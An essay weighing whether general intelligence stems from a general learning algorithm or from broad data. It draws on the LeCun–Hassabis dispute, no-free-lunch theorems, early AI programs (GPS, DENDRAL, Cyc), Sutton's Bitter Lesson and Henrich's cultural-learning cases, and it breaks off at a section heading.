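# Does general intelligence come from a general learning algorithm or from broad data? The evidence from people and language models

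## The two views and what each predicts

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in many different fields, including fields for which nothing prepared the solver. People have it to some degree. They design aircraft, prove theorems and run hospitals, none of which their distant ancestors did. Researchers disagree about where the ability comes from. Some think it comes from an unusually general way of learning in the human brain. Others think the brain learns in a fairly ordinary way, and that people are capable because they learn from an enormous and varied stock of knowledge that earlier people collected. Which view is right now matters in practice, because it partly determines whether large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which learn from more text than any person could read, will cope with fields that their training left out.

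A comment on the internet forum LessWrong, in a thread of short notes that RohanS, an AI safety researcher, opened on 31 December 2024, reduces the two accounts to a pair of formulas:

> General intelligence = (general learning algorithm) + (data)
>
> General intelligence = (learning algorithm) + (general data)

A learning algorithm here means the procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour, not the knowledge or skills a learner gains by using it. General intelligence comes mainly from this procedure on the general-algorithm view, and mainly from the breadth of what the learner learns from on the general-data view. The commenter calls this framing fuzzy and does not fully endorse it, which is fair, since nobody denies that both the algorithm and the data matter.

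People who hold the general-algorithm view tend to start from *The Power of Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that readers underrate intelligence when they think it weaker than a gun or a bank account, since human thought produced both guns and money and took a physically fragile species to the Moon. He locates this ability inside the skull and describes it as a power to search through causes and effects for a path to something that looks impossible.

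The corresponding text for the general-data view is *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people solve fairly few problems without the know-how of their culture. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's idea to AI, notes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses are only distantly related, yet they reached similar ceilings of intelligence. Humans seem to have gone far beyond that level, though they differ very little genetically from other primates. The essay explains this by arguing that data sets a basic limit to what people call intelligence. Supporters of both views can cite the Moon landing, either as a feat of brains that evolved on the savannah or as the work of engineers who had built rockets before.

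### A chess player takes up chemistry

A domain is a family of tasks that share facts, methods and regularities. Chess is one domain and organic chemistry is another. If a woman who has played tournament chess for twenty years enrols in an organic chemistry course, a chemistry problem on the first day is out of domain for her because she has never encountered its facts or methods. The same problem is in domain for her teacher, so the label depends on the learner. Any effect of her chess experience on her chemistry is called transfer. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike, as when her chess experience helps her learn Chinese chess in an afternoon, and far if they are not.

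Before her first lecture, a chemistry student already assumes that a reaction that worked on Monday will work on Tuesday, and that a short rule often covers many cases. These assumptions are part of her prior, which is what a learner assumes before seeing the data for the present task. Evolution may have built in some of her prior, and she learned the rest. If she can predict the product of a new reaction after forty worked examples and a classmate needs four hundred, she has higher sample efficiency, meaning that she reaches the same level of skill from less data.

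On the general-algorithm view, a chess player who does well in a chemistry course used the same procedure to learn chess from games and chemistry from reactions. Her knowledge of chess need not help her with chemistry, because twenty years of tournaments may have filled her memory without improving how she learns. The view is therefore consistent with chess lessons having no effect on other school subjects. It would count more against the view if people who learn one subject quickly were no quicker than anyone else at learning an unrelated one.

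The general-data view has two readings, which make different predictions in this case. On the coverage reading, wide competence is the sum of many separately learned domains. The chess player can also drive, cook and fill in a tax return because she has practised each of these, and she will be able to do chemistry once she has practised that too. She should fail on problems outside the domains she has practised. On the reusable-skill reading, people learn skills from broad data that also work in domains the data left out. From chess, she learned to look for the best reply before trusting a plan, and to work backwards from the position she wants. Chemists plan a synthesis in much the same way, working backwards from the molecule they want. At school, she learned algebra and got used to reading diagrams. Some of this helps in chemistry, so she should have partial success, and more of it the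 more structure chemistry shares with what she already knows.

The reusable-skill reading is hard to test against the general-algorithm view because broad experience might teach a learner how to learn. The learner would then have a general procedure, and someone who examined only the finished adult could not tell whether it came from evolution or schooling. The two views make different predictions for the same learner given only narrow experience. If its generality was there from the start, it should still learn a new domain readily, but if its generality depends on broad data, it should struggle. Running this experiment on children would be unethical, but researchers can run it on small models.

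### Why no learner is general without assumptions

"General" cannot mean "good at every conceivable problem", as a small example shows. Suppose each input is two bits, so there are four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A rule labels each input 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A learner sees the correct labels of three inputs, say 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 1 for 10, and has to guess the label of 11.

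Two of the sixteen rules fit the three labels the learner has seen. One is "or" (the label is 1 if at least one bit is 1), which gives 1 for the fourth input. The other is "exclusive or" (the label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1), which gives 0. For each of the eight possible sets of three labels, two rules fit, and they disagree about the fourth input. Any guess is right under one of them and wrong under the other. Across all sixteen rules, the learner is therefore right eight times, or 50%, the same as the expected result of random guessing.

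More data does not solve this problem. Ten-bit inputs have 1,024 possible values. After a learner has seen the labels for 1,000 of them, 24 remain, so 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) still fit everything it has seen. For any one unseen input, exactly half of these rules give 1. David Wolpert and William Macready proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

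This result depends on averaging over all the rules with equal weight, including the patternless ones. The actual world does not weight them equally. Suppose that switching a bit from 0 to 1 never turns the label from 1 to 0, just as turning on a second heater never cools a room. Only six of the sixteen rules satisfy this condition. A learner that assumes it will answer 1 in the example above, because "or" satisfies the condition and "exclusive or" does not. This learner is right on five of the six permitted rules, or 83%. (It can still be wrong after three 0s, where both "always 0" and "and" remain possible.) It is right on only three of the other ten rules, so its total over all sixteen is still eight. Its lower accuracy on those ten does not matter if they never occur.

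The theorem establishes that a learner needs a prior, and very little beyond that. It does not show that human learning is narrow, or rule out a single prior, such as a preference for simple rules, that works for chess, chemistry and anything else in a world with stable regularities. It also does not favor the general-data view, since evolution or a programmer can supply a prior just as earlier learning can. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay about how fast anything can learn, makes a related argument against the idea of a superintelligence that infers nearly everything from nearly nothing. A system's inferences have to be based on something, and it has to build them one upon another. A learner therefore probably needs some minimum amount of data, though the argument does not establish how much.

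### LeCun against Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts a public quarrel in December 2025 in which the theorem came up. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made the remark in the headline on a podcast. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and looks general only to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

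Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis made a weaker claim about people. He accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with the rest of civilisation up to the Boeing 747.

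LeCun and three co-authors replied at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confuse the two notions, and hold that humans have neither. They argue that even if a brain were roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they do not find obvious, its finite memory, time and attention would limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. On their account, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots, and Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other humans. They credit people instead with an excellent ability to adapt within the range of tasks that mattered to human evolution.

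The chess argument does not seem to bear on generality, because it concerns how well a system can perform a task, while generality concerns how many different things it can learn to do. A program that beats Carlsen at chess cannot learn chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks gives each task nothing. This argument succeeds against the literal claim that a system can learn everything computable. It succeeds against weaker claims only if the tasks have nothing in common, because otherwise effort on one task also helps with others. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. How much structure real tasks share is an empirical question that the theorem cannot answer.

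Hassabis's defence also has a weakness in the condition "given enough time, memory and data". A learner that needed a thousand lifetimes of study to pass one chemistry exam would still satisfy it. Someone who holds the general-data view can accept the whole statement and add that the data was what mattered. Chess and the 747 were also invented by many people over centuries, not by a single brain. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* presents a stronger version of the same position, in which human cognition is universally capable and working memory is only a quantitative limit that pen and paper can stretch. But most thinkers got pen, paper and mathematical notation from other people.

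The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up "artificial general intelligence" as a goal and instead measure how fast a system acquires new skills. On the general-algorithm side, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives nearly the same advice, which is to judge generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Mice can learn mazes, but humans are more general by this measure because they learn more complicated and stranger things and combine them better.

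The choice of measure matters for the coverage reading. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, defends a definition of general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, rather than as a unified capacity. A system that had learned ten thousand domains one at a time might well qualify under this definition, but it might not if the measure were learning speed.

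### A general learner that builds narrow solvers

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay its author calls exploratory and unconfident, contrasts two models. General intelligence is compact if a single method, not composed of narrower ones, works efficiently across real-world domains. It is an ensemble if it consists of many narrow methods joined together. If it is compact, someone who gets better at prediction in one domain also gets better in others, whereas an ensemble has to learn each domain separately. A position between the two views is also possible, because an ensemble can include a general procedure that looks at examples of a problem and then selects or builds a narrow solver for it.

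On this view, after a few years of studying chemistry, the chess player will spot a reactive group in a molecule as quickly as she spots a fork on the board. Her skill in chemistry will not help her at chess, because only the process that built both skills is general.

The essay draws its evidence from the brain. Damage to a particular region in an adult can destroy the ability to tell faces apart while leaving object recognition mostly intact, and a much rarer defect impairs object recognition but spares faces. Infants of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. This narrowing is weaker evidence against a fully general algorithm for perception than the author believes, because a perfectly general learner that saw human faces every day and never saw monkeys would presumably tune itself to human faces too. In people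 blind from birth, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that the learning machinery is flexible. The middle position roughly predicts this combination of flexible machinery and specialised abilities.

If general intelligence comes from a general learning algorithm, people can be general learners even though their trained skills hardly transfer. Much of the dispute then becomes about how many examples it takes to build a solver for a new domain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that current AI algorithms need a lot of data, and that automating the whole economy with them would take a huge amount. It proposes that AI systems that are superhuman at AI research develop a far more sample-efficient learning algorithm, which would not need millions of examples of every job.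 A sceptic who favours the general-data view will answer that most work depends on particulars nobody has written down, and that no algorithm can learn from experience it never had. This objection is strong when the particulars are arbitrary, but a better algorithm could infer those that follow from something the learner already knows.

### From people to language models

A language model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, store what it has learned. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After training, a model can also learn a task from examples in the prompt without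 any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a prompt might contain forty worked chemical reactions in a notation invented that morning. If the model then correctly predicts the product of the forty-first, it has learned something that cannot have been in its pretraining data in that form.

The coverage reading predicts that a model will work in the domains its training covered and fail elsewhere, so developers will have to add domains one at a time. On the reusable-skill reading, training on code and mathematics should also help somewhat with chemistry. The general-algorithm view gives no single forecast, because its holders disagree about whether language models contain a general algorithm. They may think next-word prediction is the wrong kind of learning and expect models to fail outside their training data, or they may agree with Hassabis that large models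 already have a general kind of architecture. LeCun is also pessimistic, though he denies that any intelligence is general. The Decoder reports that he thinks dividing the world into tokens (the small units of text that a language model handles) will not lead to human-level intelligence.

Researchers disagree about how much a language model's failure proves. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* warns against concluding that a model lacks a "core of generality" because it fails at some job, since jobs developed around human abilities. If work suited models instead, human abilities might look uneven. This warning is reasonable, but it can also make the general-data view impossible to disprove, because any failure can be attributed to uneven abilities. A fairer comparison would take a domain that is new to both a person and a model and measure what each needs in order to learn it.

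The table lists what each position predicts. The middle position has its own row because its predictions don't fully match those of either view.

| Position | Transfer in people | Data needed for a new domain | Language models on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-algorithm view | Fast learners in one domain are fast in others; practice carries far only if it improves the algorithm itself | Little, if the algorithm is good | Success if the model has a general algorithm; otherwise failure, however much other data it gets |
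| General-data view, coverage reading | Almost none between unlike domains | A full supply for each domain | Failure until developers add the domain to the training |
| General-data view, reusable-skill reading | Partial, and greater where domains share structure | Less, the broader the earlier experience | Partial success, which grows with the breadth of training |
| General learner that builds narrow solvers | Little between finished skills, though people can still acquire new ones | Enough examples to build a new solver | Success only if the model can build a solver from the examples it gets |

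## Three early programs: the General Problem Solver, DENDRAL and Cyc

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, AI researchers built three programs that each lacked a general learning algorithm, broad data or both. The General Problem Solver had a general method and almost no knowledge. DENDRAL combined a simple search with extensive knowledge of chemistry, and Cyc had broad knowledge that people entered by hand. People did most of the learning for all three, so the programs provide only limited evidence about learning algorithms.

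### A general method with almost no knowledge

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of it. GPS compares the present state of a problem with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for a permitted move that would reduce it. If that move is not yet possible, GPS sets a new goal of making it possible and repeats the process. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

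The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how it works. A small, a medium and a large disc sit in a pile on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the pile to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The most important difference is that the large disc is on A, so the method selects the move that takes it to C. Two discs lie on top of it, which creates a subgoal of moving them both to B. The medium disc can't go to B while the small one is on top of it, which creates another subgoal of moving the small disc out of the way. The small disc is free to move, so it goes to C and the medium disc goes to B. Now the small disc blocks C, so it moves onto the medium one, and the large disc goes to C. The most important remaining difference is the position of the medium disc. The small disc moves to A, the medium disc goes to C, and the small disc follows.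 This takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

The same loop can prove theorems. In a trace on the instructional-design page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, GPS has to turn one logical formula into another. It rejects one rewriting rule because it would create a problem no easier than the current one, then uses another that works. For each kind of problem, a person had to describe the states, the permitted moves and the differences that each move reduces, but the solving procedure stayed the same. According to the encyclopedia article *General Problem Solver*, no earlier program had separated its knowledge of a problem from its strategy in this way.

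GPS did not scale to harder problems because the number of possible sequences of moves grows too fast. With ten options at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Means-ends analysis avoids most of them only if reducing the visible difference is usually the right move. Even in a puzzle, it isn't always. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which GPS also worked on, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Halfway through the solution, two people have to go back to the starting side.

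*On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) describes two difficulties with programs of this type. People found it hard to translate particular tasks into the general format, and general methods were weak. Newell had made the second point in 1969, when he wrote that a method's power falls as its generality rises, because a more specialised method can exploit every extra condition in a problem. He spent much of his later career trying to overcome the inflexibility of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

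GPS is good evidence against the idea that a general way of reasoning can work without knowledge. But the general-algorithm view doesn't require that idea, because on that view the algorithm also needs data. GPS was a general problem solver, but it didn't learn from the problems it solved, so a hundred runs of the Tower of Hanoi would not have made it any better at the next one.

### How chemistry shrinks a search

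Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965 as a program for a single task, working out how the atoms in a molecule of an unknown compound were connected. It used data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the compound's molecules with an electron beam and records the masses of the fragments.

One part of DENDRAL could list every arrangement of a molecule's atoms that obeys the rules of chemical bonding. Another predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured one. But there were too many candidates, and each test was slow, so the team added a planner that used chemists' rules for reading spectra to exclude most candidates before the program generated them.

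The rule for ketones is a good example. A ketone contains a carbon–oxygen pair of mass 28 with a carbon chain on either side. The molecule often breaks next to this pair, which leaves with the left chain in some fragments and with the right chain in others. Together, those two fragments have the mass of the whole molecule, M, plus a second copy of the pair:

x₁ + x₂ = M + 28

A compound with the formula C₆H₁₂O has an M of 100. If its spectrum has peaks at 57 and 71, they add up to 128, as the rule requires. Subtracting 28 from each leaves chains of mass 29 and 43, which have two and three carbon atoms. Only two structures fit, one with a straight three-carbon chain and one with a branched one. When Feigenbaum and colleagues tested the program on 3-hexanone, a ketone with this formula, the planner reduced 91 plausible structures to the correct one.

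The team also tried relying on general theory. At each step in building a candidate molecule, the program consulted its full theory of how molecules break up. This failed partly because the theory was slow to run, and partly because it was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the program built molecules from the centre outwards. Specialised rules worked far better. The team estimated that rules for amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, could make the program up to thirty thousand times faster than its most general methods did.

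Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) gives the following figures for an amine with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N.

| Information added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---:|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum | 1 |

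Feigenbaum concluded from results like these that a program's power comes from its knowledge. In a note in Stanford's library catalogue, he identifies the 1971 paper as the first publication of this "knowledge is power" generalisation.

However, the table supports a slightly different conclusion, that DENDRAL's power came partly from expertise and partly from better evidence about the sample. By far the largest cut came in the last row, where the program got both new rules and a new measurement of the sample. NMR can show how many methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens, at the end of a chain) a molecule has and what they are attached to. This molecule has three, two of them on the nitrogen. The other eighteen carbons must then form one straight chain, because any branch would add another end. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a chemist without the measurement would have been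 stuck too.

DENDRAL's expertise was also narrow. It matched or beat human experts on some families of molecules but performed at or below a novice's level on most of chemistry. Feigenbaum and colleagues considered a proposal for making such programs general, which they called the "big switch" hypothesis: a general problem solver is a set of specialist programs plus a switch that selects the right one. This is close to the coverage reading. In support, they observed that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, which fits the idea that human expertise consists largely of stored patterns.

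When DENDRAL had no specialist for a molecule, it fell back on its general procedures. Another program used the general theory of mass spectrometry to derive new specialists for alcohols, ethers, amines and two families of sulphur compounds. This resembles the middle position, on which a general procedure builds narrow solvers, although people supplied the theory and the procedure worked only in chemistry. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective, describes automating the acquisition of knowledge as the project's route to generality. The group best known for "knowledge is power" therefore also thought that a general system would need to acquire knowledge for itself.

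### Common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 after building two programs that made discoveries of their own. The first, AM, applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about a hundred simple mathematical concepts. The second, Eurisko, ran for thousands of hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed this on how little the programs knew at the start, not on their methods or a lack of computing time. If a learner can only attach new knowledge to what it already knows, a program that starts with almost no knowledge will learn very little.

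Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument for Cyc begins with specialised programs like DENDRAL. For many useful tasks, 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competent performance, but such a program fails badly just outside its field. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. A person in the same position can fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then think of the current as water and look for leaks, and as a last resort hit the device. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program needs very broad knowledge to cope with surprises. This is similar to the reusable-skill reading, because general knowledge and analogies are meant to help with problems that nobody prepared for. They also counted methods of reasoning as knowledge, and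 doubted that intelligence needed any undiscovered control mechanism.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand, because a program that knows little learns slowly. Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, writing down what each author had assumed readers knew. A reader told that a furnace consumes coke to turn ore into metal, for example, can infer that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the whole job would require about a million "frames", or concepts. One of their calculations multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. They expected the work to take two person-centuries over about ten years and to cost $50 million. In a second decade Cyc would learn mostly by reading, and it might then reach human breadth and depth of knowledge.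 They described the evidence for this timetable as only suggestive.

Cyc did become very large, reaching tens of millions of assertions by later counts, though an assertion is a smaller unit than a frame. But the planned shift from hand entry to rapid learning from text never happened. When the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat* interview introduced the project, it had been running for nearly forty years and was still trying to solve the problem of common sense. Lenat had always accepted long odds, and the profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

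Cyc's disappointing results are evidence against writing common sense down by hand, but weaker evidence against broad data itself. A child learns what water does by pouring and spilling it as well as by being told. Cyc had only statements about water in a formal language and very little ability to learn from anything else.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content

Cyc came under dispute in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc ever since. But he thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge range of possibilities. He also put much more weight on architecture, the machinery that produces knowledge. He argued that it was better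 to be able to generate facts from general principles than to be told a great many facts, and that entering words into a database did not supply the machinery that gives them meaning in a human mind.

Hanson defended the project in "I Heart Cyc", a post in the debate's collected edition by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues. He found it plausible, as Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, that researchers overrated architecture and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If so, one architectural discovery was less likely to cause a sudden leap in AI. He also thought that serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source was nearly as large and integrated. He expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing.

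Developers instead trained language models on ordinary writing, and Cyc played no important part. The later review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* lists "Cyc is not a promising approach to machine intelligence" among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge. Yudkowsky agreed with that claim and Hanson disagreed. A commenter on the review takes Hanson's position to imply that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) couldn't work, since each skill would need its own engineering.

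That seems too harsh on Hanson's argument about content. Language models know vastly more than any program of 2008, and this knowledge accounts for much of what they can do, though Hanson was wrong about how a machine would get it. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but this doesn't establish that architecture matters most. Language models needed both the training text and the algorithms and computers that could learn from it.

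### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against hand-entered knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program.

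The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper, and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

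Lenat and Feigenbaum had anticipated part of this. They thought that knowledge would beat raw computing power on most hard problems, because the search grows exponentially while a faster computer only divides it by a fixed amount. But they thought a large enough speed-up might be enough for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time, which are also two of Sutton's examples. His other examples, and the later success of language models, are more damaging to their programme. They mocked the hope that everything would work "if only our neural net were big enough", but much of the progress since has come from bigger networks.

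Even so, Sutton's lesson is compatible with both the general-algorithm and general-data views, because it concerns whether people build knowledge into a system or the system learns it. Sutton credits speech recognition's success partly to "huge training sets". Someone who holds the general-data view can accept his whole history and add that data became plentiful at the same time as computing power.

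Go is Sutton's strongest example for the general-algorithm view, because a program that plays against itself produces its own training data and needs no human games. But self-play works in Go because the rules determine exactly who won each game, and the program learns only to play Go. A program can't generate experience in chemistry the same way, from a short set of rules. Language models follow Sutton's advice in using a general learning method and a great deal of computing power, but they learn largely from a record of what people have already discovered.

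## People cut off from their culture, and children compared with apes

Like language models, people get most of their knowledge from what others have already found out. If the general-data view is right, a capable adult cut off from the relevant knowledge should fail at problems that local people solve every day. If the general-algorithm view is right, the same adult should be able to work out much of what is missing, given enough time. European explorers often unintentionally tested this when they were stranded in places where other people lived well.

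Henrich builds much of his case in *The Secret of Our Success* on such episodes. He starts from the puzzle that people live in an immense range of habitats but have few genetic adaptations to particular ones, which he also sets out in a lecture of the same name (Henrich, 2016). They must therefore adapt mainly through learned behaviour. Henrich holds that no individual could discover enough of it in one lifetime, so people copy others, and small improvements add up over generations. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), he believes the human brain tripled in size over the last two million years because people needed to acquire, store and organise this know-how.

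In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use the Inuit of the central Arctic to show how much there is to learn. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter finds one of its breathing holes, smells it to check that the seal still uses it, and probes the ice chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He covers most of the hole with snow, places a bit of down over the rest, and stands still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. He also needs the right harpoon, layered caribou-skin clothing and a stone lamp that burns seal fat, since there are no trees for firewood.

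### Burke and Wills at Cooper's Creek

Robert Burke and William Wills left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. They came close enough to the north coast to find tidal water, then turned back with John King and another man, who died on the way. In April 1861 the three survivors reached their depot at Cooper's Creek, a few hours after the men waiting there had given up and left.

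The three could not carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest colonial outpost, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, and their last camels died. They also failed to catch fish or game. The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a clover-like fern with seed pods that can be crushed into flour. Relations broke down after Burke fired his pistol during a dispute over stolen goods. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker even when they had plenty of it. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King survived because he made contact with local people, according to Kay's (2018) review of *The Secret of Our Success*. They fed him until a search party arrived in September.

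Henrich's explanation is that badly prepared nardoo is mildly poisonous. It contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. A lack of this vitamin causes beriberi, which leads to weakness and eventually death. The Yandruwandha washed the flour with a lot of water and baked it in ash, which probably removed or disabled much of the enzyme. The explorers had watched local people do this but copied only part of the method. They could hardly have discovered the rest by trial and error, because the harm built up slowly and felt much like hunger.

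This is decent evidence that intelligence and a strong motive don't quickly replace inherited know-how, but weaker evidence about why the men died. Nobody can now tell beriberi from starvation or scurvy as the cause, and OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, a teaching page on Henrich's cases, includes disease among the causes of death in such expeditions. Poor leadership mattered too. Trojan Press' *Cooper's Creek* blames most of Burke's problems on Burke himself and contrasts him with Alfred Howitt, who led the search party quickly and efficiently through the same country.

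Three exhausted men with a few weeks to live are also a poor sample of human reasoning. A healthy group of fifty with five years might have done much better. Henrich's cases are mostly failures, which make more memorable stories, but a fair test would also count parties that got lost and coped.

### Better comparisons from the Arctic

Boyd and colleagues describe two expeditions to King William Island. John Franklin's two ships got stuck in the ice there in 1846 with a large library and food for three years. When the food ran short, his men tried to walk out, and all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik Inuit, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle sled dogs, and brought his crew through safely.

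The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals, but they also say that the region is unproductive even by Arctic standards and that its people lived in small groups. It is doubtful whether a hundred expert seal hunters could have lived off one stretch of coast.

Their example of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland avoids most of these problems. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of this isolated population, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They remembered that these tools had existed but could not recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin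 Island arrived around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

These people were healthy, experienced in the Arctic and even knew what they were trying to build. A defender of the general-algorithm view can fairly reply that a small group struggling to eat has little time for experiments, but this implies that the algorithm needs many people and many years to produce a kayak.

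### Methods that work without an explanation

Some inherited methods work even though their users cannot say why. Bitter manioc, a root crop also known as cassava, contains compounds that release cyanide. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but could leave enough poison to harm people who ate them for years. A woman who skipped the slow steps to save time would see no harm for a long time, so she does better to trust the recipe.

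Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa, generally without these methods, and badly processed manioc still poisons people there. But many African communities make it safe by soaking and fermenting it, so people can evidently rebuild a method over generations.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying without understanding works while conditions stay the same but can fail when they change. If the usual materials run out or the task changes, someone who has only memorised the steps of a technique often cannot adapt it, while someone who knows why it works can. This is an argument for causal knowledge, though culture can pass on the reasons for a technique along with the steps.

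*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reviews three laboratory experiments on this question. Derex and colleagues ran the first in Lille in 2019. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. A wheel is easier to spin when the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is initially high and forward. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

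Across fourteen chains, average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first person's final attempt to 145.7 on the fifth person's. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their attempts, students saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. The first people in the chains scored 4.60 on average and the last scored 4.47, so understanding had not improved along with the wheel.

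In another fourteen chains, students also passed on a written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Many of the theories covered only one of the two principles. Students who inherited such a theory tried fewer kinds of wheel and learned less about the other principle.

Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with ninety people and found a similar rise in speed. They also graded the written theories, which improved over the first four positions in the chain. Better theories correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the ten-pair test correlated with neither theory quality nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test is flawed, because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare them. Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon, who ran the second version, had already concluded that technical reasoning matters.

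The Gothenburg theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because everyone after the first person had read a predecessor's theory and could earn a good grade by repeating it. But the Lille students may have reasoned more than the main result suggests. With twelve positions on each of four spokes, there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels, and a whole chain tries only twenty-five. Yet the first students, who inherited nothing, finished at 80% of the maximum speed. They apparently had useful intuitions about where to put the weights, even if they couldn't answer questions about them.

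### Pinker's cognitive niche

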